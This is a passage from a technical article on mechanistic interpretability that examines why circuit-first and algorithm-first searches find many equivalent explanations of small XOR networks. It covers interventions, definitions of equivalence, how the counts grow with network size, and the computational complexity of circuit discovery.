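The "P or Q" column is identical to P, since both are NAND of the inputs, and the "not P" column is identical to "neither P nor Q", since both are AND. The other two columns are XOR ("P and not Q") and its negation, XNOR ("P implies Q"). Although R's gates have several names, R therefore holds either XNOR or AND, and S holds either NAND or XOR.

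That leaves three groups among the first 12 interpretations:

- In 1 to 4, R holds XNOR and S holds NAND.
- In 5 to 8, R holds XNOR and S holds XOR.
- In 9 to 12, R holds AND and S holds XOR.

The fourth pairing, AND with NAND, is impossible because R and S would be 0 and 1 on both (0,0) and (0,1), so the output neuron could not produce different outputs for the two inputs.

Interpretations 5 to 8 show most clearly how the duplicates arise. In these, R and S are always opposites, so the output neuron receives only (1,0) and (0,1). Its gate must output 0 on the first and 1 on the second, but can output either value on (0,0) and (1,1). Four gates fit, and the search counts each as a separate interpretation. In each of the other two groups, two gates fit one of the hidden neurons and two fit the output neuron, which again gives four interpretations.

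Exchanging P and Q gives three more groups, for a total of six. Within each group, every neuron has the same value on every real input.

The raw number also depends on which gates the search may use. None of the 24 interpretations assigns XOR or XNOR to a neuron as a gate on its incoming values. Excluding them is reasonable because a single neuron can't compute either, but both would fit the reachable states. If the search had allowed them, the same six groups would have contained 64 interpretations.

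### What the six have in common

The six come from the thresholds in the published list. R's activation is below 0.151 on the mixed inputs (0,1) and (1,0), between 0.151 and 0.397 on (0,0), and above 0.397 on (1,1). R therefore reads as XNOR with a threshold of 0.151 and as AND with a threshold of 0.397. S also has three levels, and reads as NAND with a threshold of 0.777 and as XOR with a threshold of 0.987. P and Q each have two possible thresholds, one for NAND and one for NOR.

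Four neurons with two possible thresholds each give 16 combinations, six of which allow the output neuron to compute XOR. The six interpretations are six ways of dividing the same activations into 0 and 1. If a variable could take three values, one description would cover all six. For example, R would be low on mixed inputs, intermediate on (0,0) and high on (1,1), and the other neurons would be described similarly. The choice among interpretations arises only because every variable must be binary.

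The six also share an algorithm. Take interpretation 2, whose output gate is "S and not R". Substituting its gates for S and R gives

$$(P\vee Q)\wedge\neg(P\rightarrow Q)=(P\vee Q)\wedge P\wedge\neg Q=P\wedge\neg Q$$

Interpretation 1 is ¬(P → Q), which is equivalent to P ∧ ¬Q. The rest of the first 12 simplify to the same formula, and the other 12 simplify to Q ∧ ¬P. Since one of the two neurons is NAND and the other is NOR, every interpretation amounts to "NAND and not NOR", or AND(NAND, OR), which is Bob's algorithm and not Alice's.

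Interpretations 1, 3 and 6 yield the same formula, ¬(NAND → NOR), without any simplifying, because their output gate is "not R", which ignores S. They count as three interpretations because S has a different label in each.

| What counts as the same interpretation | Number |
|---|---|
| The same gate in every neuron | 24 |
| The same value in every neuron on every real input | 6 |
| The same gates in P and Q, and the same function from P and Q to the output | 2 |
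| The same algorithm after simplification, wherever its steps are located | 1 |

The last line is nontrivial because it keeps the intermediate steps in the first hidden layer, not just the XOR output that all 24 share. Alice's algorithm also computes XOR, but no simplification of its last step turns its first steps into NAND and NOR.

How far to merge interpretations depends partly on how equivalence is defined. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. For circuit 8, the result depends on what "fits" means. If a network only has to pass the consistency test on real inputs, the 24 interpretations merge into exactly six groups, because a network that passes under one member of a group passes under all of them. If the network must also respond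 correctly to interventions, all 24 remain distinct. Sun and Toneva build their theory on causal models, so the second reading is closer to theirs. They also warn that comparing algorithms without fixing a level of abstraction leads to pathological definitions, which is a reason for caution about the last line of the table.

Their experiments also suggest that counting explanations misses how similar they are. They designed six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10, four by sorting the list and two by counting to find duplicates. They built each program into 100 transformers and compared the internal representations with a score that is high when two programs are hard to tell apart. The score averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs but 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. Two explanations can therefore be different but closely related, as interpretations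 1 and 2 of circuit 8 are, and a count gives that pair the same weight as Alice and Bob.

### Gates that agree until someone intervenes

The reply to the objection is that gates with the same values on real inputs can still make different predictions. In interpretations 5 to 8, for example, two interchange interventions on R produce the combinations of R and S that never occur naturally, and the four output gates predict different results.

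| Base | Source for R | R, S | R implies S | not R | S | S and not R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (0,1) | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | (0,0) | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each gate implies a different pair of outcomes for these two interventions, so the results can match at most one gate. The four gates are different hypotheses about the network, and circuit-first search keeps all of them because it never runs the interventions.

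The first intervention also distinguishes between some of the six groups. In interpretations 1 to 4, S holds NAND, which is 1 on the base (0,0). Setting R to 0 gives the output neuron the same combination it receives on (0,1), so the output should be 1. In interpretations 9 to 12, S holds XOR, which is 0 on the base, and the output should stay at 0.

Interventions on the first hidden layer would eliminate half the list. R rises when the input changes from (0,1) to (0,0), which raises both P and Q, and also when it changes from (0,1) to (1,1), which lowers both. A neuron that takes a weighted sum can do this only if one of its weights is positive and the other negative. With the network running on (0,1), lowering one of P and Q alone to its value on (1,1) would therefore raise R, while doing the same to the other would reduce R from a level that already reads as 0.

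Interpretations 1 to 12 require R to read 1 when P alone is lowered. P and Q then both read 0, and "P implies Q", "not P" and "neither P nor Q" all give 1 for those values. Interpretations 13 to 24 require the same when Q alone is lowered. Only one of the two changes can have the required effect, so at least 12 of the 24 must fail. Which 12 fail depends on the signs of R's weights, which the published list doesn't include.

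Within the remaining half, the members of each group of four disagree about some state that an intervention can produce, so each group can keep at most one member. The intervention on R also rules out one group or another. At most two of the 24 interpretations could therefore survive if the search extended its consistency test to intervened states. This test would be stricter than requiring a perfect IIA, which compares only the final outputs, because it would also check the readings of intermediate neurons.

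These eliminations count against the network's explanation only if behaviour in unreachable states matters. Grant and colleagues argue that whether it matters depends on the claim being made. An unnatural state may activate a pathway that the network never uses on real inputs, in which case the result is little evidence about normal operation. It may also change the network in a way that shows only in some other context. "Not R" and "R implies S" are the same gate for a researcher who only wants to know what circuit 8 computes on the four inputs, but they are different gates for one who wants to predict what happens when another part of the network changes R.

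Studies of larger models suggest that misleading interventions occur but are often uncommon. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) looked for interventions that produced the expected answer through activity outside the model's normal range. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on such activity in individual units. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% in one setting, which used a restricted search method on a subject–verb agreement task. The distance between an intervened state and natural states was a poor indicator of misleading interventions. On one task, it was worse than chance at identifying successes that worked through a pathway the researchers had planted.

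For circuit 8, the number 24 overstates the disagreement about real inputs. But an available experiment would refute most of the 18 discarded interpretations, so they are not all duplicates.

### Larger circuits and missing interpretations

Circuit 8 was chosen for its short list, so it may not be typical. There is some reason to expect more duplication in larger circuits. A neuron with two incoming connections has four possible combinations of incoming values, and four inputs can in principle produce all of them. A neuron with three has eight, and four inputs can produce at most half of those, so at least half of its truth table goes unchecked. This would help to explain why the average circuit in the same network has 80 times as many interpretations as circuit 8, although larger circuits also offer more thresholds to choose from. Dividing the 114,230 interpretations by four, the ratio found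 for circuit 8, would therefore not give a reliable count of distinct ones.

The rule of one neuron per gate causes the opposite error. In the hand-searched network from *Paper Spotlight*, Alice and Bob both rely on variables spread over several neurons. Circuit-first search would report the copies, the AND and up to 16 versions of the output gate, but would miss both students' algorithms.

Merging duplicates can't correct this, because the search never listed the missing interpretations. Unreachable states inflate the number of labels for a given set of neurons, whereas the one-neuron rule can make the search miss a whole algorithm. If circuit 8's P and Q respond equally to (0,1) and (1,0), they can't yield Alice's variables even in combination, just as a hidden layer with only OR and NAND can't. A search that allowed groups of neurons might find Alice's variables in the full network, which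 has a third neuron in its first hidden layer.

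## Starting from every candidate algorithm and locating it in the network

Algorithm-first search looks for candidate formulas in a network's activations. Unlike circuit-first search, it can match a single step to several neurons and tests every match with interventions. In the network that contains circuit 8, Méloux and colleagues found that 4 of 56 formulas fit, all of them versions of Bob's algorithm rather than Alice's. In their main example, however, both algorithms fit.

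### The procedure

1. List every formula that computes the target gate using AND, OR and negation, up to a depth of 3. Depth is the number of AND and OR gates on the longest path from an input to the output, and negations don't add to it.
2. Treat each intermediate step of a formula as a variable.
3. Assign each variable a group of neurons, with no neuron in two groups. Try every possible assignment.
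4. Measure the IIA of each variable separately.
5. Keep the assignment as a perfect mapping if every variable has an IIA of 1.
6. Discard variants of the same mapping, and count the rest as perfect minimal mappings.

Méloux and colleagues assume that each neuron either computes a single AND or OR or passes a value along, so a formula for a network with two hidden layers and an output layer can be at most three gates deep. For XOR this gives 56 formulas, counting A ∧ B and B ∧ A as the same.

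Trying every assignment takes little compute at this size. A (2, 3, 3, 1) network has six hidden neurons, so there are 3⁶ − 2 × 2⁶ + 1 = 602 ways to assign two variables to separate, non-empty groups of them. Each assignment needs 2 × 16 = 32 interventions.

The rule in the last step is hard to interpret. Under this rule, a perfect mapping is minimal if no other mapping has "larger images", compared by set inclusion. If the image is the set of neurons that holds a variable, it would keep the largest groups of neurons, which is an odd meaning of "minimal". The mappings that Méloux and colleagues publish suggest the opposite rule, as explained below.

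### Two algorithms in the main example

For the main example, Méloux and colleagues tested only two formulas, which they chose by hand. Bob's algorithm is the AND of OR and NAND. Alice's is the OR of "x₁ but not x₂" and "x₂ but not x₁". Each formula fits the network in more than one place, and the two have 159 perfect minimal mappings in total.

There are only 6 × 5 = 30 ways to give two variables one hidden neuron each, or 60 across the two algorithms. If a mapping is identified by its neurons alone, at least 99 of the 159 mappings must therefore spread a variable over several neurons. The paper doesn't break down the total by algorithm or layer, so it isn't clear how much of it reflects the choice of algorithm and how much the choice of location.

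Alice's and Bob's algorithms are different, but they can both fit a network without competing. Suppose the three-neuron network from *Paper Spotlight* has a second hidden layer:

$$g_1=\sigma(h_1-h_3-\tfrac12),\quad g_2=\sigma(h_2-h_3-\tfrac12),\quad y=\sigma(g_1+g_2-\tfrac12)$$

Bob's variables are in the first hidden layer, with OR in {h₁, h₂} and NAND in h₃. Alice's are in the second, with one neuron each. Every interchange intervention succeeds for both students, and no two variables share a neuron. The two explanations are incompatible by Méloux and colleagues' definition because they name different algorithms, but each correctly describes one stage of the same computation. The trained network may not work this way, but if it does, part of the apparent conflict comes only from describing different layers.

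### Four formulas in the appendix network

For the appendix network, Méloux and colleagues tested all 56 formulas and published every mapping that passed. Here, J, K and L are the neurons in the first hidden layer, and U and V are the first two neurons in the second hidden layer. Each formula's number is its position in the list.

| Formula | Where its steps are | Mappings |
|---|---|---|
| 1: NAND ∧ OR | NAND in K; OR in J or L | 2 |
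| 2: ¬(AND ∨ NOR) | AND in K; NOR in J or L | 2 |
| 39: ¬(AND ∨ NOR) ∧ OR | AND in K; NOR in J and OR in L, or the reverse; ¬(AND ∨ NOR) in U or V | 4 |
| 40: ¬((AND ∨ NOR) ∨ NOR) | AND in K; one NOR in J and the other in L, either way round; AND ∨ NOR in U or V | 4 |

Formulas 1 and 2 are the same algorithm with the labels 0 and 1 swapped. By De Morgan's law, ¬(P ∨ Q) equals ¬P ∧ ¬Q, which turns formula 2 into formula 1. Each step of formula 2 negates a step of formula 1 and is in the same neuron. IIA can't distinguish them, because an interchange intervention copies an activation from one run to another regardless of whether the researcher labels it 1 or 0. Formulas 39 and 40 are related in the same way. Méloux and colleagues write that their larger experiments exclude trivial variations such as negated gates, but this list contains them. Merging each pair reduces the four formulas to two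 and the 12 mappings to six.

Formula 39, the longer one, computes XOR and then combines the result with OR. Since XOR is 1 only when OR is 1, the last step changes nothing on real inputs, and the formula simplifies to NAND ∧ OR. Every interpretation of circuit 8 simplified to the same algorithm.

Interventions would eliminate at least half of the 24 interpretations of circuit 8, but which ones depends on unpublished weights. If P and Q in that circuit are the neurons J and K, the mappings favour interpretations 13 to 24, which put NOR in P and NAND in Q.

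After merging, the main difference is whether OR is located in J or in L. The longer formula can also use either U or V for its extra step.

### Why the OR signal is in both neurons

Méloux and colleagues treat each mapping as a separate explanation. Comparing them shows that they can't all be right, and that neither J nor L alone is a good answer.

First, formulas 1 and 39 predict different outputs when the network runs on (0,0) with L set to its value on (0,1). Formula 1 has OR in L, so OR becomes 1 while NAND stays at 1, and the output should be 1. Formula 39 can also have OR in L, but its XOR step is still 0, so the output should be 0. The network gives only one output, so at most one of these mappings can have an IIA of 1 under the published definition, although the paper lists both. The search may have treated the two copies of OR in formula 39 (one of them negated) as a single variable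 and changed them together. That would remove the conflict, but the paper doesn't describe it.

The two formulas agree about K, which is enough to locate OR. Setting J and L to their values on a source input while keeping K at its base value puts the layer in the same state as swapping the base and source inputs and intervening on K. K passes all its interventions, so {J, L} must also pass as a location for OR.

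This also clarifies the rule for minimal mappings. The published list includes J alone and L alone but not the pair, whereas a rule that kept the largest groups would have included the pair but neither neuron alone. Keeping the smallest groups would produce the published list, and so would testing only single neurons.

The pair is also a better answer than either neuron alone. With only the inputs (0,0) and (0,1), each first-layer neuron can take its value from either input, which gives eight states. Two occur naturally, and each of the other six results from intervening on one neuron. If formula 1's mappings are correct as published, the formula predicts the outcome of each intervention.

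| J from | K from | L from | Output | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) | 0 | none |
| (0,1) | (0,1) | (0,1) | 1 | none |
| (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,1) | 1 | OR in L |
| (0,1) | (0,1) | (0,0) | 0 | OR in L |
| (0,1) | (0,0) | (0,0) | 1 | OR in J |
| (0,0) | (0,1) | (0,1) | 0 | OR in J |
| (0,0) | (0,1) | (0,0) | 0 | NAND in K |
| (0,1) | (0,0) | (0,1) | 1 | NAND in K |

The third and sixth rows differ only in K, yet their outputs differ. NAND is 1 on both (0,0) and (0,1), so a plain NAND signal would be the same in both rows. K must therefore have different activations on these two inputs, and the difference affects the output. If Q is K, this agrees with the thresholds for circuit 8, which put Q above 0.693 on (0,0), between 0.230 and 0.693 on the mixed inputs, and below 0.230 on (1,1).

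The search misses this because it intervenes on one variable at a time. For the mapping with OR in L and NAND in K, if we run the network on (0,0) and set both neurons to their values on (0,1), both variables are 1, so the algorithm outputs 1. But the network is then in the state in the sixth row, where it outputs 0. The mapping with OR in J fails the same way in the state in the fourth row.

The pair {J, L} doesn't have this problem. Together with K, it covers the whole layer, so changing both variables leaves no neuron at its base value, and an intervention on K alone could always produce the resulting state. A test that changed both variables at once would reject both of formula 1's published locations and accept one that the list omits.

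### When two algorithms count as the same

Formulas 1 and 39 agree on every real input but differ under intervention, so whether they are one algorithm or two depends on the definition. The rule that Sun and Toneva propose, under which two interpretations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other, can be stated more exactly. Fix the neurons a network has, and a class Π of permitted mappings. An implementation of an algorithm A is any version of the network's computation, such as a setting of its weights, that A fits under at least one mapping in Π. If Π⁻¹(A) is the set of all implementations, then

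$$A_1\equiv A_2\iff \Pi^{-1}(A_1)=\Pi^{-1}(A_2)$$

Sun and Toneva also define a distance between algorithms that aren't quite equivalent. They match each implementation of either algorithm with the implementation of the other whose activations on the task are most similar. The distance is the largest difference in activations between matched implementations.

Under this rule, formulas 1 and 2 are equivalent because any mapping that fits one also fits the other. Alice's and Bob's algorithms are not equivalent, because a network whose first hidden layer computes only OR and NAND fits Bob's algorithm, but no mapping can recover Alice's variables from that network.

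Whether a network that fits formula 39 also fits formula 1 depends on Π. Suppose Π lets a variable occupy a group of neurons. If a network with three neurons in its first layer fits formula 39, with AND, OR and NOR in one neuron each, it also fits formula 1, because OR can occupy two of those neurons together. But a network with only three working neurons, which compute OR, NAND and the AND of the two, fits formula 1 and not formula 39, which has four variables that each affect the output and so needs at least four working neurons. The formulas are therefore compatible but not equivalent, since formula 39 is formula 1 with the added claim that the OR signal has two copies, both of which must be on. If Π allows only single neurons, a network that fits formula 39 need not fit formula 1.

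Two extreme cases in the paper show how much Π matters. If the algorithm is a complete description of the network and Π contains a single mapping, the only implementation is the network itself, and no two networks share an interpretation. If the algorithm is a single step from input to output and Π contains every mapping, every network that performs the task is an implementation. Sun and Toneva call the spread of an algorithm's implementations its interpretive compression, and a more compressed description is simpler but fits more networks.

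No one can list all the implementations of an algorithm in a large model, so the paper estimates equivalence by sampling. The method alters parts of a model that don't affect its behaviour on the task, which produces new implementations of the same unknown algorithm. It then checks whether one model's internal representations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of a second model. Sun and Toneva explain the intuition in their conference slides, which is that if two models use the same interpretation, suitable perturbations of one can make it look like the other. When the task was to complete a sentence with the right name, the equivalence score averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, but at least 0.73 within each family. This matches earlier work that found different circuits in the two families.

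This procedure compares two models, so it can't determine which of several explanations is right for one model. Only the exact definition helps with the four formulas, and using it requires first deciding which mappings to allow.

### What the search leaves out

A formula that fails the search may still describe the network. The search assigns whole neurons to variables, but a network can store a variable in a weighted combination of neurons, as the rotated AND network does. The search also requires each variable to have a separate group of neurons, so it misses Alice's algorithm in the original *Paper Spotlight* network, where her two variables share h₃.

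The choice of gates is another restriction. In the eight states above, the network outputs 1 when at least two of three conditions hold: J has its value from (0,1), L has its value from (0,1), and K has its value from (0,0). A single neuron can compute this majority vote by adding its inputs and comparing the sum with a threshold, but the list of formulas has no gate that does this. The formulas can express the vote only by combining several ANDs and ORs. Their variables are also all binary, whereas K has at least three levels that matter.

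On the other hand, the list contains formulas that add little. Formula 39 is a shorter algorithm with redundant steps added, and it still passes. A greater depth limit would allow more such formulas. The fraction 4/56 therefore depends heavily on how the list treats rewritten formulas. If every formula has a De Morgan twin, as the four published ones do, counting each pair once reduces the 56 to 28.

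### When any mapping is allowed

Allowing weighted combinations of neurons would correct some of the false rejections, and more complex mappings would correct more. But Sutter and colleagues proved that, under the assumptions set out earlier, if the mappings can be arbitrarily complex, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves that task.

Those assumptions suggest how such a mapping can work. If no layer gives two different inputs the same activations, the mapping can identify the input from the activations and calculate the value of any variable in any algorithm. When an intervention changes some of these values, the mapping must convert the result back into activations. Since every layer can produce every output, the mapping can choose activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. The mapping then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the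 network. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as a form of extreme overfitting, because it needs complete information about the network and its hidden states.

Allowing unrestricted mappings would make the search uninformative for the appendix network. A trained network's activations on (0,1) and (1,0) are rarely exactly equal, and an unrestricted mapping could use a tiny difference to recover Alice's variables. If the network meets the assumptions, every formula on the list that has few enough variables for the available neurons would pass. The search rejects 52 of the 56 formulas only because it limits mappings to groups of whole neurons.

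To test whether such mappings can be learned in practice, Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds. The simplest selects whole neurons, as Méloux and colleagues do, but adds them one at a time instead of trying every group. The second rotates or reflects the layer before selecting coordinates. The third is a neural network whose computation can be reversed exactly. They trained the second and third kinds to make the original network's output match the algorithm's under intervention, then measured IIA on new examples.

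The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover the IIA above 80% on an untrained vector-matching network. The algorithm tested on Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, determines whether the names in a sentence appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, then picks the name that should come next. With a complex mapping, this algorithm perfectly fitted randomly initialised models of every size, although untrained models can't do the task and the two smallest models never learn it.

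One candidate algorithm for the vector-matching task was harder to fit. It copies the first vector and computes the answer from it in a single step, and its IIA stayed near 50% with all three kinds of mapping. Further tests suggested that the hidden layers still contained the vector, and Sutter and colleagues attributed the failure to the limited capacity of their mapping.

Simpler mappings better distinguished models that had learned the task from those that hadn't. The largest Pythia model began to learn the name task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer mapping had a nearly perfect IIA throughout training, including before the first step, whereas the linear mapping's IIA improved roughly as the model did and neared a perfect score only at the end. This looks like evidence for linear mappings, though Sutter and colleagues write that they can't formally justify the inference. They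 also note that the linear mapping's IIA sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, so even a linear mapping may do some of the task itself.

Testing a mapping on new inputs may be a better safeguard. When the training and test sentences contained different names, the complex mapping's IIA was low, which suggests that it had memorised names instead of finding a variable that the model uses. An XOR network has only four distinct inputs, so a mapping fitted to all of them can be tested only on noisy copies of the same four.

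## How the number of explanations grows with network size

The counts so far come from networks with three neurons in each hidden layer. A larger network contains more circuits and more places to put a variable, so more explanations might pass. But XOR needs very few neurons, and if a larger network uses only a handful of its neurons to compute it, the number of explanations might hardly change.

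Méloux and colleagues tested this with networks of shape (2, k, k, 1), with k from 2 to 5. They trained many networks of each size on XOR, starting from different random weights, and ran both searches. The median number of explanations rose from 38 at k = 2 to about 910,000 at k = 5 in circuit-first search, and from 8 to about 3,700 in algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

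Circuit-first search was unlikely to find only one explanation at any network size, because several gates can fit the same neuron when some states are unreachable, as in circuit 8. The 2% figure is more informative, because every mapping used to calculate it passed interventions and the larger experiments exclude mappings that differ only in their labels.

### Idle neurons and spare copies

Idle neurons can raise the count in circuit-first search. Suppose a perfect circuit has two neurons in its second hidden layer, and the network also has a first-layer neuron whose connections are too weak to change any rounded answer. That neuron can join the circuit with three choices of input (x₁, x₂ or both) and three choices of output (either second-layer neuron or both). Counting the option of leaving it out, one perfect circuit becomes ten. If the circuit has three second-layer neurons, it becomes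 22. These circuits differ only in connections that don't affect the rounded answers, so the count can rise even if most of the network is idle.

This problem affects algorithm-first search less. Changing an idle neuron has no effect, so it can't by itself hold a variable that should affect the output. It could join a group of neurons that already holds the variable, but a rule that keeps only the smallest groups would discard the enlarged group. The rise from 8 to 3,700 is therefore better evidence that the additional neurons take part in the computation.

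A larger number of mappings isn't evidence of more algorithms, though. In the appendix network with k = 3, m = 2 first-layer neurons could hold OR, n = 1 could hold AND, and r = 2 second-layer neurons could hold the extra step of the longer formula. The short formula then has mn = 2 mappings, and the longer one, which needs two separate copies of OR, has m(m − 1)nr = 4. These match the published counts, and including the relabelled twins brings the total to 12. In a hypothetical network with k = 5, m = 3, n = 2 and r = 4, the same four formulas would have 2 × (6 + 48) = 108 mappings, nine times as many.

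Spare copies of a signal can also rule out explanations instead of adding them. If three neurons carry the same signal and the output follows any two that agree, changing one neuron doesn't affect the output, so mapping a variable to that neuron alone fails. The search then has to map the variable to a pair of neurons. How fast the count grows therefore depends on whether the copies act separately or compensate for each other, which the totals don't show.

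### Candidates and survivors

A (2, k, k, 1) network has 2k connections from the inputs, k² between the hidden layers and k to the output, or k² + 3k in total. Keeping or dropping each of them gives 2^(k² + 3k) combinations.

Most of these combinations contain neurons that lead nowhere, so the number of proper circuits is smaller. Each first-layer neuron is either absent or present with 3 choices of incoming connections and 2^k − 1 choices of outgoing ones, which makes 3 · 2^k − 2 options. These choices settle the second layer, because a neuron there belongs to the circuit exactly when something feeds it, and it must then keep its connection to the output. Subtracting the empty circuit and the circuits that use only one input, which can't compute XOR, leaves

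$$N(k)=\left(3\cdot 2^{k}-2\right)^{k}-2^{\,k^2+1}+1$$

The last column below gives the number of ways to assign two variables to separate, non-empty groups of hidden neurons. These assignments are the search space for a short formula in algorithm-first search.

| k | Connections | Combinations of connections | Circuits using both inputs, N(k) | Placements of two variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
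| 2 | 10 | 1,024 | 69 | 50 |
| 3 | 18 | 262,144 | 9,625 | 602 |
| 4 | 28 | 268 million | 4.3 million | 6,050 |
| 5 | 40 | 1.1 trillion | 7.3 billion | 57,002 |

From k = 2 to k = 5, the number of circuits grows by a factor of about 105 million, while the median number of circuit-first explanations grows by a factor of about 24,000. The number of placements of two variables grows by a factor of 1,140, and the median number of mappings by a factor of about 460. In both searches, the number of candidates grows faster than the median number that pass the tests, but these comparisons are too rough to show that the tests become more selective in larger networks.

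Circuit-first search is harder to assess because its candidates are circuits but the explanations it produces are interpretations of those circuits, and one circuit can have thousands of interpretations or none. In the two networks with k = 3 that Méloux and colleagues describe in detail, 0.6% and 0.9% of the circuits using both inputs were perfect. The same rates at k = 5 would give between 45 and 64 million perfect circuits, many times the median number of explanations. So either a much smaller share of circuits is perfect in the larger networks, or most perfect circuits there have no interpretation, or the search didn't cover all of them. The second possibility is plausible because an interpretation needs a gate that fits at every neuron, and a larger circuit has more neurons where this can fail.

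For algorithm-first search, how the growth in mappings compares with the growth in placements depends on the length of the formula. For a formula with four intermediate variables, the number of placements increases about 250,000-fold, from 24 at k = 2 to 5.9 million at k = 5. The median number of mappings grows far more slowly than that, but nearly as fast as the number of placements for a formula with two variables. Because the median combines formulas of different lengths, no single ratio is the right one.

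### What biases the counts

Méloux and colleagues tested only circuits with a sparsity above 0.3. If sparsity is the share of connections that a circuit leaves out, a circuit at k = 5 can keep at most 27 of the 40 connections. The limit excludes only about 12% of the circuits that use both inputs, but those are the most likely to match the full network's answers, because the network can often lose a few weak connections without changing its answers.

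Among circuits with at least one interpretation, larger ones also tend to have more. If each hidden neuron had two acceptable readings, a circuit with four hidden neurons would have 2⁴ = 16 interpretations and one with ten would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The cut-off therefore probably lowers the totals by much more than 12%. The same multiplication inflates the growth in interpretations with network size, since a circuit with ten hidden neurons can have 64 times as many as one with four even if the neurons in both are equally ambiguous.

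The effect of the cut-off on the trend is harder to judge. Under the same definition, the share of circuits it admits rises with size, from 32% at k = 2 to 65% at k = 3, 81% at k = 4 and 88% at k = 5, so some of the reported growth would come from the rule itself. But the rule can't have worked this way in the smallest networks. At k = 2 it would allow at most six connections. With an ordinary, monotonic activation function, the only kind of circuit that small that can compute XOR has a single first-layer neuron feeding both second-layer neurons. Every later reading then depends on the reading of that neuron, which would have to be XOR or its negation, and a single neuron can compute neither. No network with k = 2 would therefore have any interpretations, yet the reported median is 38. Either the smallest networks were exempt or sparsity is defined differently here. If they were exempt, the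 reported growth is too small, because the rule removed the largest circuits only from the larger networks.

The main figure also leaves out networks for which a search found no valid explanation. Including them would lower the medians, most of all at the sizes where such failures were common. If failures were concentrated among small networks, the true growth would be steeper than the figure shows. Leaving these networks out also hides a kind of failure that differs from finding thousands of explanations.

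The choice of permitted gates also matters more in wide networks. At k = 5, when an output neuron has five incoming connections, at least 28 of the 32 combinations of incoming values are unchecked, so at least 2²⁸ truth tables (about 268 million) fit equally well. The median count was only 910,000, so the search evidently used a much shorter list of gates.

### Why four sizes don't give a scaling law

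Explanations were almost never unique at any of the sizes tested, and both searches found many more of them in the largest networks than in the smallest. The two searches have different biases, and those biases alone are unlikely to have produced such large increases in both. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* also found significantly more equivalent circuits in networks with larger hidden layers. On their conference poster, Méloux and colleagues claim only that the problem "does not disappear when increasing the size of the network", which the results support.

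Establishing a numerical law would require much more evidence. Two simple curves pass exactly through the circuit-first medians at k = 2 and k = 5. One is a power law, with the count proportional to the number of connections raised to the power 7.3. The other is an exponential, with each additional connection multiplying the count by 1.4. Between those two points, the curves differ by at most a factor of about 5.5. But at k = 10, where a network has 130 connections, the power law predicts about 5 billion explanations and the exponential about 10¹⁹.

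It is hard to choose a growth curve because the range of k is narrow and networks vary. A constant growth factor per step in k would put the median at k = 3 near 1,100, but the two published networks of that size have 45,543 and 114,230 interpretations. These networks may be unusual, growth may be fastest between k = 2 and k = 3, or the cut-off may have removed most of the interpretations that a full search finds. The algorithm-first counts also vary. One of these networks had 159 mappings for two formulas, and the other had 12 for all 56.

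All four network sizes also share a task with only four distinct inputs, so widening the network adds neurons but no new inputs that could tell the candidates apart. In a network trained on a richer task, the number of test cases would normally grow along with the number of neurons. The extra neurons would add candidates while the extra test cases would rule some out, and the XOR results can't show which effect would be larger.

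### Why complete enumeration stops here

Enumerating circuits much beyond k = 5 is impractical. A program that tests a million circuits per second would need about two hours for the 7.3 billion circuits in one network with k = 5, about a year and a half at k = 6, and about 38,000 years at k = 7. These times cover only the search for perfect circuits in a single network, not their interpretation.

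Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, give strong reasons to doubt that any algorithm can avoid testing circuits one by one for every network. They study MLPs and define a circuit as a set of neurons and the connections among them, which is a coarser definition than the one used in the XOR searches. A network with k = 5 has ten hidden neurons, which form only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, compared with a trillion combinations of connections. But the number of subsets still doubles with each additional neuron, and 100 hidden neurons have about 10³⁰.

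Their central object is a sufficient circuit, which reproduces the network's output when run alone. On a fixed set of inputs, this is equivalent to having zero circuit error. Finding a sufficient circuit is trivial if size doesn't matter, since the whole network qualifies, but finding a small one or counting them all is hard.

| Task | On a given input | On every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit with at most u neurons | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
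| Count the sufficient circuits with at most u neurons | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Count the minimal ones among them | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Find a small set of neurons that overlaps every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Find a sufficient circuit and one neuron it can't do without | polynomial time | open |

A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, which means time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Checking a circuit is easy in this sense because it only requires running the circuit and comparing the outputs. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and none of them has a polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt but nobody has disproved. The class #P contains the corresponding counting problems, such as counting the ways to make a logical formula true. The class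 Σ₂ᵖ contains NP as well as questions of the form "is there a circuit that works on all inputs?", where even checking one proposed circuit may require searching through the inputs.

The counting results bear most directly on enumeration, because any method that lists all the circuits also counts them, so listing can't be easier than counting. Adolfi and colleagues studied counting because a heuristic search has a good chance of finding a suitable circuit if there are many. But a researcher would then also face many competing explanations. Their theorems show that no efficient method can compute the number of circuits for every network, but they don't show that the number is large.

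Adolfi and colleagues use parameterized complexity to examine whether the difficulty comes from depth or from the size of the circuits. This method tests whether a problem becomes manageable when some chosen quantity stays small, however large the rest of the problem is. Finding and counting bounded circuits doesn't become manageable when the quantity is the network's depth, its numbers of input and output neurons, or its largest weight and bias, nor when it is the size, depth or width of the circuit. This result depends on a second unproved assumption, that the classes FPT and W[1] differ, which plays the same role here as P ≠ NP. The width of the network's layers can't join the list alongside depth, because a network with few layers and few neurons in each is small enough to search exhaustively. The XOR experiments keep depth and the number of inputs fixed and increase the width.

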